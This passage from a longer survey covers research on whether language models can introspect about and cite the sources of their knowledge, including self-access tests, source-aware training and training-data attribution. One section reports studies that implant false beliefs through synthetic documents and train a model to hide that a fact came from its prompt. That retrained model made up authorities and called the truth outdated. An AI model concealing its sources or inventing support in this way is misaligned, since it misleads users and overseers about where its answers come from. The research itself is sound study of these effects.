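Suppose a model answers "Paris" and reports that it got the answer from the attached document about France. Anyone reading the conversation could have said the same, so the report, even if true, is not evidence that the model has special information about how it produced the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether that matters. Comşa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), propose a modest definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and a causal process connects that state to the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), reply with the example of a person whose temperature is taken while they sleep. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly says that they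 have a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report, so the report meets the definition, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

Song and colleagues therefore require self-access, meaning that the model's method must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without that limit, an outsider could exhaustively analyze the model's workings, and the comparison would be unfair.

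They applied this test to a setting also called temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models given the same text, and no more accurately than chance.

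For source reports, the test requires cases where the visible text doesn't reveal the source. If 100 answers all appear in the attached passage, but 80 came from the passage and 20 from the model's weights, an observer who always says "the passage" will be right 80 times. A model that is also right 80 times has therefore shown no self-access.

People can pass a similar test. In Schaper and Bayen's experiment, half of the objects came with the unexpected room, so an observer who knew only what belongs in a kitchen would have been right about half the time. The students were right about three-quarters of the time. In the multinomial model, the observer could match the students' guessing but not their source memory. But people don't have self-access to everything. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites studies in which people made up explanations for their own behaviour,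 or judged how well they had memorised something by how familiar it seemed.

The best-known evidence for self-access in models comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did so better than a second model trained on the same facts about the first. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models can differ in many ways, so each may predict itself better without looking inward. It instead compares models with nearly identical knowledge, and finds that a model's stated judgements about language match its own word probabilities no better than they match those of a similar model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence on self-access mixed.

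Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a task closer to source reports. Other researchers had asked models to predict how strongly their internal activity favoured a stored fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt that the capital was Rome. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later processing. These classifiers did as well as the models or better, so the models' success was not evidence that they had examined their own internal activity. In one comparison with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%.

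If researchers change a model's internal activity directly, an observer can't read the answer from the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes reported the change correctly. Singh and colleagues accept that this requires a model to have access to its own states, but doubt that it shows the model monitoring them. When they used only the prompt to push four open models towards a concept, the models often reported that someone had tampered with their activity. The models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting its cause.

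*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking for internal computation that a model uses both to make a decision and to report on it, which doesn't depend on judging what the report says. Afendulev and colleagues take a related approach to source reports. They altered a model's internal state after it had answered but before anyone asked for the source, and found that the report depends on this state. This meets Šekrst's causal requirement in a narrow setting. But they kept only cases where the model's original report fitted the document, and an observer could have given the same reports by comparing the document with the answer. Self-access would show only where that comparison suggests the wrong source, for instance when the document contains the answer but the model took it from its weights.

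## Training experiments: can a model learn which document a fact came from

Models may be bad at naming sources only because nobody has trained them to do it. Researchers can test this by labelling each training document, then asking the model for a fact and the label of the document that stated it. Two groups have done this since 2024. Their models learned to cite training documents, but seldom just from seeing facts and labels together, and they usually needed practice at recalling the label that goes with a single fact.

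### Labelling the training documents

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams", and each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier joined the first three letters of the people's surnames, so a document about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston was "bro-goo-aus-joh".

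The researchers first trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents and their identifiers. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite the right identifier, and tested it on the other half. The model had never practised citing the test documents, so it could cite them correctly only if it had linked their facts to their identifiers during the first stage.

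Placing the identifier only once, at the beginning or end of a document, worked poorly. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model then linked the identifier to the document as a whole, while each test question was about a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better: the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers. A model trained without identifiers answered 80.9% correctly, so learning the sources did not make the model worse at recalling facts.

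An identifier at the end of the document could also work if the model learned to write out the rest of the document before citing it. Similarly, a person might recall the rest of a conversation to work out who was speaking.

Because the identifiers contained parts of surnames, the model could have guessed them from the question. To check, the researchers compared its ten best guesses for pairs of people who shared a surname. The lists hardly overlapped, so the model wasn't guessing from the surname alone. The surname may still have narrowed the choice, since in their example of two people called West, most of the model's top guesses contained "wes". In a better check, they replaced the identifiers with random eight-digit numbers, which offer no clue. The model still named the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers.

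Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing time. In the experiment's early trials, the model wrongly linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents, much as people attach a remembered location to another word they studied at about the same time. To prevent this, the researchers had to stop the model from using one document while processing the next.

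### Why extra copies of a fact were not enough

Language models often fail to answer questions about a fact that appeared only once, in one form, in their training data. This is rarely a problem for developers of large models, because web text repeats most facts many times. In a small experiment, researchers have to add the repetition themselves, which they call augmentation. Khalifa and colleagues compared two ways of augmenting the data.

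One method was to copy each fact into several other documents, which had their own identifiers. This improved the model's answers but not its citations. The other method was to make extra copies of each document, keeping the same identifier but reordering the sentences. This improved the citations too.

We would expect the first result from complementary learning systems theory. When Lora Johnston's employer appears in four documents, the model gets four chances to learn the employer but only one to learn each identifier. Shuffled copies repeat the fact and the identifier together, and the changing order stops the model from relying on a fixed sequence of sentences.

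A fact that appears in four documents has four correct sources, which complicates the scoring. If the researchers accepted only the original document, they marked some correct citations as wrong, and the citations may have improved more than the scores suggest. Even so, the experiment that copied facts across documents is the closest of these to ordinary training, where the same fact appears on many pages.

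### From invented biographies to real documents

Khalifa and colleagues used documents made up of short sentences in a few fixed patterns. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents that the model could not have seen before. The model cited documents by title and could use only titles in the collection, so it could cite the wrong document but could not invent one.

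In the simplest method, passive indexing, the model reads a stretch of a document followed by its title and has to learn the connection for itself. In active indexing, it also trains on exercises that another language model has written from the documents. Some exercises go from source to fact, naming a document and asking about something in it, such as how a television series fits into a director's career according to the article about him. Others go from fact to source, asking a question that requires information from several documents and providing a sample answer that gives the title after each claim.

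The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on the scientific papers and the invented documents. After the first stage of training, every version of the model was trained to answer questions with citations. Citation precision is the percentage of the model's citations that named the document the question came from.

| Training on the documents | Science: answer score | Science: citation precision | Invented: correct answers | Invented: citation precision |
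|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 0.6 | 24.2 | 0.9 |
| Passive indexing | 65.7 | 2.4 | 24.8 | 2.4 |
| Title after every fact | 62.4 | 2.5 | 27.1 | 2.5 |
| Active, source to fact only | 65.6 | 23.6 | 30.3 | 12.6 |
| Active, fact to source only | 66.5 | 30.8 | 29.1 | 21.6 |
| Active, both directions | 66.6 | 32.6 | 31.9 | 24.4 |

On the science questions, active indexing raised citation precision from 2.4 to 32.6, while the answer score rose only from 65.7 to 66.6. (The answer score is an average rating by another model, not the percentage of correct answers.) Training can therefore make a model much better at naming sources while barely changing how well it answers. This supports the suggestion that models recall facts better than sources largely because of what developers train them to do. Training doesn't explain the whole gap, since about two-thirds of the citations were still wrong.

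Putting the title after every fact barely helped here, although a similar method had worked for the invented biographies. Each question about the biographies covered almost exactly the content of one sentence. Real questions often paraphrase a document or combine several parts of it, so the model has to recognise the fact in a form that never appeared next to the title.

Practising from fact to source helped more than practising from source to fact, perhaps because it looks more like the test. The difference was larger in the smaller model, which had 3 billion parameters. Its precision on the science questions was 17.6 after practising from fact to source, but only 3.0 after practising from source to fact. So learning what a document says did little to help this model identify the document from a fact.

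Size alone doesn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues also gave the science questions to GPT-4.1, a much stronger commercial model from OpenAI, along with three examples of how to cite. It scored 93.0 for its answers and 0.0 for its citations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers could not restrict GPT-4.1 to titles in their collection, and it had not been specially trained on those titles.

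The exercises also lengthened the training text to about seven times its original length. In a separate test with the invented documents, training made the model worse at predicting text from Wikipedia and scientific papers. Most of this decline probably came from training on such a narrow collection, since a version trained without titles did worse on both than the version with active indexing.

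### Recognising a document without being able to cite it

Huang and colleagues had the model read the invented documents more often to see whether this would make passive indexing work. They measured how often the model's first choice of title was right when it received the full document, part of it, or only a question and an answer.

| What the model received | Passive indexing | Passive, with more repetition | Active indexing |
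|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| Question and correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| Question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

Repetition nearly tripled the model's success with full documents, but it did not help when the model had to cite a source for its own answer. In passive indexing, the title always comes after a long stretch of the document. Each repetition gives the model practice at predicting the title from that stretch, but not from a single fact in different words. Someone who rereads a book might likewise learn to recognise any page of it but not think of the book when one of its facts comes up in conversation.

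Huang and colleagues interpret the fall from 7.8% to 6.0% as overfitting, meaning that the model learned the exact training text at the expense of more general use. But their main test on these documents had 1,000 questions, so a difference of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. When they counted a citation as correct if the right title was among the model's ten best choices, repetition raised the score from 19.6% to 22.4%. The safer conclusion is that repetition made little difference to citation.

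These figures also help show whether a model lacks information about a source or has it and can't use it. After the extra repetition, the model usually gave the right title when shown a document's full text, so its weights clearly contained something that connected documents to their titles. It usually didn't give the right title when asked about a single fact. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann's participants also did better when they saw the source again, but a complete document gives much more help than that, and most users who ask a model for a source don't have the document.

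After active indexing, the model was better at citing the source when it had the correct answer than when it used its own, presumably because a wrong answer often leads to the wrong document. But in 6.2% of the cases that Huang and colleagues checked, the model gave a wrong answer and still cited the right document. A double dissociation would require cases like these, where the fact is lost but its source is kept, and they are hard to find in patients. The model's errors are weak evidence for one, because the question itself can point to the document. A model that has not learned Boston's plans for communications technology can still guess that a document about Boston contains them.

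### Memory or a good guess?

Titles describe what documents are about, so a model may cite a plausible title without having linked it to the fact. This is clearest with Wikipedia, where the title is often the name of the person or thing in the question. Without extra training on the articles, Qwen2.5-7B had a citation precision of 20.0 on questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 0.6 on the science questions. In a preliminary test, a smaller model's Wikipedia citations were right more often than its answers.

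Huang and colleagues used the invented documents to test for guessing. For each question and answer, they ranked all 6,822 titles by how similar they were in meaning. The true title ranked 208th on average, and more than nine times in ten another title was closer, so choosing the closest title would usually fail. They then divided the questions into four groups by how obvious their titles were.

| How obvious the title was | Average rank of the true title | Citation precision |
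|---|---|---|
| Very | 2nd | 55.9% |
| Fairly | 10th | 49.6% |
| Not very | 60th | 40.1% |
| Hardly at all | 761st | 40.0% |

The model did better when the title was obvious, as would someone guessing a plausible source. But it was still right 40% of the time when the title was little help, and its precision did not fall further as the average rank went from 60th to 761st.

We can use the reasoning of the multinomial model to make a rough estimate of how much guessing contributed. Suppose the model had linked 40% of the facts in every group to their documents, and that guessing never worked for the least obvious titles. In the easiest group, it would then have had to guess for the remaining 60%, and the precision would be

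0.40 + 0.60 × *a* = 0.559

where *a* is the probability of guessing the right title. This gives *a* ≈ 0.27. On these assumptions, about 16 of the 56 correct citations in every 100 were guesses. The real share may be higher, because the similarity ranking measures only one kind of clue. A model might also narrow the choice by the style of the documents or by topics that tend to occur together.

Some of the wrong citations look like guesses too. When asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to communications technology, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" instead of the document about Boston's infrastructure plans that contained the answer. It also correctly gave the date of the last game of Copenhagen's basketball season, but cited the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen instead of the piece about amateur sports in the city that the date came from. These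 errors resemble those of the students who had forgotten about the toothbrush and guessed that it was in the bathroom.

Other errors are harder to explain this way. The model gave a sound answer about why online communities decline as they grow, but cited a document about the far right in Canada for three of its five claims. A reader who didn't know the answer would be unlikely to choose that title.

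### Does the model cite what it learned from?

Even a correct citation in these experiments may not name the causal source. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.9 without any extra training on the papers and 66.6 after active indexing, so it could evidently answer about as well from its earlier training or by reasoning. Active indexing taught it which paper went with an answer it could often have given anyway. In such cases the paper is a supporting document, as when a student cites Watson and Crick after learning about the double helix from a textbook.

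Huang and colleagues argue that active indexing makes the two kinds of source coincide, because the model trains on each fact and its title at the same time. Their argument is more convincing for the invented documents, which no model could have read earlier. But Qwen2.5-7B answered 24.2% of the questions about them correctly without training on them, so it must have guessed or worked out some answers. Khalifa and colleagues' biographies come closest to guaranteeing the causal source, because each fact was made up and appeared only in one document and its shuffled copies. For real text, researchers have to trace an answer back to the training data by other means.

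Active indexing also doesn't test the prediction that reworking content weakens its tie to the source, because the exercises keep the source's title with each restated fact. The method puts facts into many new wordings and improves citations, but this doesn't contradict the prediction.

A direct test would train a model on restatements that omit the title and compare its citations with those of a model trained on the same number of restatements with the title. To better match the experiments in which people claimed ideas they had improved, the model would also have to write the restatements itself. Huang and colleagues found that paraphrases without question-and-answer practice helped less than active indexing. That comparison shows the value of practice with titles, but not the effect of leaving the title out.

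### Knowing when but not where

A model might retain some information about its training without any labels. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's internal activity records how recently it learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about them. They divided the people into six groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on each group's facts in turn.

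The researchers then asked the model about each string and recorded its internal activity. The average activity for each of the six groups lay along a line, in the order the model had trained on them. A probe trained on this activity could tell people in the first group from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy. These were people the probe had not trained on, so it had not merely memorised their groups. It was less accurate for groups closer together in the training order.

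The model did not report this information unprompted. In a simpler version with two groups, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it further to say which stage a string came from. It was then right about 80% of the time on strings it hadn't practised on, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model could use the information after this training, but the researchers don't claim that models use it in ordinary answers.

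The signal was also surprisingly durable. The researchers trained the six-stage model for 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together. Although nothing in this training rewarded the model for keeping the groups apart, a probe could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy.

The signal behaves more like the strength of a memory than a timestamp. When the researchers returned to an earlier group for a seventh stage, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Training on one group for three times as long also pushed it in that direction, though not far enough to put the groups out of order. The researchers expect that a large enough difference in training would. Huppert and Piercy's patients similarly confused how often they had seen a picture with how recently they had seen it. Neither the strength of the model's activity nor its confidence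 in its answers explained most of the signal.

Recency can't identify a document, because many documents share the same place in the training order. Telling six stages apart takes at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information, while picking one of Khalifa and colleagues' 100,000 documents takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. Similarly, a person who is sure she learned something this week may not know whether she read it or heard it from a friend.

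The signal also seems to be tied more to the person in the question than to any particular text about them. To test this, the researchers included every person in both training stages but used different questions in each, such as date of birth in one and occupation in the other. A probe could identify which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it could not distinguish the stages at all. The model's activity therefore indicated fairly well how recently a name had appeared in training, but only weakly when a particular statement about that person had appeared. Identifying the document a fact came from would require the second kind of information and more.

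### Claims that outlast a warning

Knowing the source of a claim matters partly because it helps people judge whether to believe it. If a user tells a model that some of its training documents were false, the model should ideally doubt what it learned from them. People often fail to use such warnings, as Marsh and Fazio found with readers of stories that contained errors.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how to make a model treat a false claim as true. They generated 40,000 documents for each claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them along with ordinary web text. The claims ranged from plausible, such as a golfer turning down an offer from a rival tour, to "egregious", such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. They say a model believes a claim when it uses the claim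 in related tasks, defends it when challenged and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

The researchers then warned the trained models that they had just learned something false, and told them to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief in the false claims fell only slightly. The models also still believed most of the claims after a debate in which another model pointed out the contradictions that followed from them.

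Ordinary training may explain this. Training on each sentence that states the claim adjusts the weights to make similar sentences more likely, and a later warning in the prompt doesn't change those weights. The egregious claims were easier to dislodge, perhaps because they contradict a lot of other text the model has learned from. People can also reject a claim based on its content alone.

The form of the question could also matter. When the researchers asked the models to find what was false in a text that repeated the claim, the models usually failed unless the claim was among the least plausible. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false in such a text. Like the people in the false-fame experiments, the model had relevant information that it didn't apply until a question prompted it to.

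The apparent quality of the source made little difference to what the models believed. Slocum and colleagues found about the same level of belief whether they rewrote the documents to include real, well-known people and institutions, invented but believable ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Earlier research had suggested that models can learn to trust documents that look reliable. That may require training in which reliable-looking documents regularly turn out to be right, a pattern that models can't learn from a set of documents that all repeat one claim.

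Slocum and colleagues also asked models to identify the false information they had recently trained on. Models sometimes named the right topic, but they named it about as often when asked for *true* information from recent training. They seem to have named the topic because it was prominent, rather than from a memory of training, and to have accepted whatever the question said about its truth. When the researchers made the topic less prominent, by mixing in ordinary web text or starting each document with a neutral tag, the models identified it much less often, but their belief in the claim stayed largely the same.

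Training can even stop a model from attributing a fact to the prompt that supplied it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. Before this training, Qwen3-8B often acted on such a fact, but its answers almost always mentioned that the prompt had supplied it. The researchers trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each document following a prompt that stated its fact. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

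The retrained model sometimes made up authorities to support the fact and dismissed the truth as outdated. It was more likely to credit the prompt for facts about events after its original training had ended. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model directly for using a fact without naming the prompt, which made it name the prompt even less.

The model's output resembles source amnesia, but the source was still in the prompt. The researchers also examined the model's internal activity, using a method that translates it into related words. When the original model processed a false fact, the method produced words such as "false" and "wrong", but it mostly did not for the retrained model. This is evidence about whether the model registered the fact as false, but it doesn't show whether the activity still distinguished a fact in the prompt from one in the weights. The retrained model may have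 kept that information and stopped reporting it.

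## Tracing studies: does the named source match what the model learned from

Researchers who plant invented facts in a model's training data know where it learned them. For facts from ordinary text, they have to work backwards from the model's answer. They can search the training data for texts that state the answer, or estimate which texts made the model more likely to give it. These methods often pick different documents, so a text that supports the answer may not be what caused the model to give it.

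### Searching for texts that state the answer

The simplest searches rank documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to rare words. BM25, a standard formula for this, doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents for any model that gave the same answer.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for exact matches between a model's answers and its training data. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For one OLMo model, that data contains 3.2 billion documents. In about 4.5 seconds, the tool finds the longest strings of words in an answer that also appear in the data, keeps the rarest, and shows up to ten documents for each. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool showed pages containing those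 words, so a reader could judge whether to trust the pages.

A match shows that the model had a chance to learn the words from that page, but it may have learned them elsewhere. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer, or even as evidence that the answer is true, since a page could contain the words while denying the claim. If a string appears in more than ten documents, the tool picks ten at random, so the pages it shows for a well-known fact are only a sample.

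The lack of a match proves even less, because a model can put a fact into new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, breaking longer passages into short strings that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

Searching by name has a similar problem, because it can miss relevant passages and return irrelevant ones. An article about a Buffalo Bills player may call his team "the Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", while "Buffalo" elsewhere means the city. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled every such mention they could identify in English Wikipedia, so that researchers can search for the team itself. More than 97% of the passages this search returned were relevant, compared with as few as 27% for string searches.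 But even a perfect search would show only which passages the model could have learned from.

### Estimating which texts changed the answer

Nobody can afford to retrain a model without each of several hundred million documents in turn, as Worledge and colleagues' test would require. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended them to models with up to 52 billion weights. The basic formula is

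influence of *d* on *q* = g(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(*d*)

where *d* is a training document and *q* is the question with the model's answer. The gradient, g, is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that describes how to change the weights to make a text more likely. Multiplying the two lists together, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows whether learning *d* would also make the answer more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the model's overall errors rise as the weights move in different directions. Including its inverse allows for the rest of the training data, which holds some weights in place more firmly than others.

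Suppose a model had only two weights and we ignore H. If changing the weights by (3, −1) would make the answer more likely, a document that pushes them by (2, 1) scores 3×2 − 1×1 = 5. A document that pushes them by (−1, 2) scores −5, so learning it would make the answer less likely.

Real models have billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate H. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point where no small change would reduce the errors, which is rarely true. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the estimates performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason they give is that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in what it does.

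### Influential texts that don't state the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two approaches on a model with 8 billion weights. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, they searched all 365 million passages of the training data with BM25; Gecko, a search tool that compares meanings; and TrackStar, their own influence method.

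To test a passage's influence, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The table shows the average for each method's ten highest-ranked passages.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

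BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the ones known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while the ones TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

Some of the influential passages seem to have supported a guess. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage TrackStar ranked first was about Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California. The model may have learned nothing about Shumye and inferred an Ethiopian city from his first name. If so, it had not learned the fact from any document, and any source it named would have been wrong about where its answer came from.

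Chang and colleagues also traced models with 154 million and 1 billion weights. TrackStar ranked passages stating the fact higher when the model was larger or had trained for longer. They take this as a sign that better models rely more on texts that state the facts. There was still a wide gap between the texts that stated a fact and those that most influenced the model, even in their largest model, which is small by current standards.

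Their test of influence is limited because it measures what a passage would teach the finished model, which may differ from what the model first learned from it. Someone who already knows that Paris is the capital of France would learn almost nothing from rereading the page where they first read it. The test also favors TrackStar, which uses the finished model's gradients, because the test's extra training step follows those same gradients.

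In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another after removing the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact the first had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. On 3,221 facts with reasonable support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

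That drop was small because the second model gained roughly 160 facts while losing 261, about 40% of those the first had known. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers trained each model only once. The second model still produced about 60% of the facts the first had known, even though the researchers had removed nearly every sentence that could have stated them. It may have guessed these facts from general patterns, or the filter may have missed sentences that used unusual names.

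The researchers then applied influence methods to the facts that the second model had lost. With one of the better methods, 66% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The method may have overrated these fragments, because the researchers had adjusted the scores in a way that favours very short texts. But sentences that mention only one half could also have helped the model, for example by making "Buenos Aires" a more likely answer to any question about a city.

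### A fact with a thousand sources

A model whose training data names the capital of France on 1,000 pages learned the fact from those pages together, not from any one of them. If it needed any 50 of those pages to learn the fact, researchers would have to remove 951 before its answer changed.

Tracing methods could still identify the group of documents, but the usual ones do this badly. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, such as a computer function that always returns the same value. They spread each fact over between 1 and 50 differently worded documents and measured what share of these each method found. TRAK, an influence method, found about 90% when there was one document per fact and less than 10% when there were 50. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. All 50 documents counted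 as correct, so the lack of a single source can't explain the decline.

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how the methods score a document. Only a few words in each document carry the fact, and averaging over the whole text dilutes their effect on the score. The standard gradient for a word also shrinks as the model's probability for that word, *p*, rises, in proportion to 1 − *p*. At a probability of 99% it is 50 times smaller than at 50%, so the facts a model has learned best can be the hardest to trace. Chang and colleagues suspected something similar when they found that, for the most common facts, fewer of the most influential passages stated the fact.

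Removing the 1 − *p* factor from the gradient and counting only the ten highest-scoring words let several methods find nearly all the documents about the invented functions. The gradient change also helped with real facts. The researchers removed the highest-ranked documents from a benchmark introduced in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) and retrained the model. With both changes, removing the documents that EK-FAC chose lowered the model's accuracy by 46%, compared with 30% before. Methods can therefore identify groups of documents that matter, even when no single document does.

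Several questions about the source of a common fact still have answers:

- *Which documents state it?* A search can answer this, and it is usually what a reader who wants to check the fact needs to know.
- *Which group of documents did the model need?* Researchers can remove a whole group, such as every encyclopedia, and retrain. The answer may be that the model needed none of the groups they tried.
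- *When did the model first meet it?* Gottesman and colleagues trained models for which they can look up which training steps mentioned a given person or place. But models also forget facts during training, so the first encounter may have left nothing behind.
- *Where did this wording or mistake come from?* A thousand pages may give the right date for a battle and only one a misprint. If the model repeats the misprint, the likely sources are that page and any copies of it.
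- *Who established it?* Watson and Crick described the double helix, however many textbooks repeat it.

A model can draw on its prompt as well as its training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) sorted questions by whether the answers appeared in the training data of a small open model. Even when given a document containing the answer, the model did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in its training data, so some of its correct answers probably depended on both sources.

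### Recognising a book without knowing its words

Language models may name the source of a famous book's content more easily than they recall the content itself, whereas people usually find the source harder to recall. *Speak, Memory* (2023) introduced a test in which a model is given a short passage from a book with a character's name removed and has to fill in the name. The passage contains no other names, so the model can seldom work out the answer without knowing the book.

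*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this test with passages from 20 well-known novels, and also asked models for each book's title and author. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified the book for 92.3% of the English passages but supplied the missing name for only 38.6%.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the passages in the title test still contained the character's name. Hiding the name reduced the average score across models from 63.8% to 33.6%. Titles still seem to have been easier, since only GPT-4o scored above 33.6% on the missing names. The next best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 33.1%.

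The models almost never gave the right title for books published in 2024, which were probably too recent to be in their training data, so they weren't recognising books from style alone. When they were wrong about the older books, they usually named another popular book, much as people guess a plausible source.

Repetition is a likely explanation. Reviews, summaries and study guides mention a famous novel's title alongside its characters and scenes, while most of its sentences appear only in copies of the book, so the title is the part the model sees most often. Huang and colleagues' invented documents had no such reviews, and their model could recognise a whole document but seldom cite it for a single fact until it was trained to.

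*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes giving Llama 3.1 70B the opening paragraph of the novel *Sandman Slim*. The model continued for many paragraphs and mentioned both "Sandman Slim" and the hero, James Stark, but the researchers could not identify any text copied from the book.

Naming the right book doesn't show that the model learned the passage from it, since a study guide could have taught it the connection.

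### Comparing named sources with traced ones

No published study seems to have asked a model which training document an answer came from and then compared its reply with the documents that influenced the answer. Khalifa's and Huang's groups checked whether their models named the document that contained the fact, but not whether that document had caused the answer.

The nearest comparisons use material in the prompt rather than training data. *OmniTrace* (2026) asked a model to cite part of the supplied material after each sentence. The researchers then hid either the cited parts or an equal number chosen by their tracing method. With written documents, hiding the traced parts did 1.7 times as much damage as hiding the cited parts, so the model's citations were a poorer guide to what it had used than the tracing method. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trained a model to name the information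 it had relied on. The researchers determined which replies were right by experimentally changing that information.

A similar experiment on training documents could use a small model whose training data is public. It would have four steps:

1. Add invented facts to the training data, some in one document and others in 50. Give the documents titles that don't reveal the facts, and train the model to cite titles using a separate set of facts.
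2. Ask the model for each fact and its source. Ask another model, which never saw the documents, to choose the most plausible title for the same answer.
3. Trace each correct answer with a search and an influence method. Then retrain without the documents each method ranked highest, and separately without the document the model named, to see which removals change the answer.
4. Compare the named source with the documents whose removal mattered.

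Researchers should choose their tracing methods in advance. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that they could otherwise pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

If the model named the documents that mattered more often than the second model did, that would be evidence that it had information about its sources and wasn't just guessing well. If it named documents that stated the fact but whose removal changed nothing, it would be citing supporting documents rather than causal sources. For the facts that appear in 50 documents, the researchers would have to remove documents in groups and count an answer as correct if it named any document from a group that mattered.

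## Experiments within one conversation: the prompt, the model's knowledge and its own words

Researchers can check a model's source reports within a single conversation more easily than they can trace its answers to training documents, because they know who supplied every word and can change a document and ask again. Most of the open models in one recent study couldn't reliably identify their own words in a conversation, even though having the conversation in the prompt should make this easier. Other experiments show that when a model reports whether an answer came from a document, the report depends on information left over from answering the question. That information may indicate only that a relevant document was available, not whether the model used it.

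### Which words were the model's own?

Psychologists often test reality monitoring with pairs of words. *Reality monitoring impairment in schizophrenia reflects specific prefrontal cortex dysfunction* describes a version that uses well-known pairs such as "bacon and eggs". People see both words of some pairs. In other pairs the second word is reduced to its first letter, and they complete it themselves. Later they see the first word of each pair and say whether they saw or imagined the second.

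Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard adapted this task for *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. The model received one word, followed by either a second word to copy or a blank to fill with any word. It rated how closely the two words were related, classified the second word as supplied or its own, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights, and two of Meta's Llama models.

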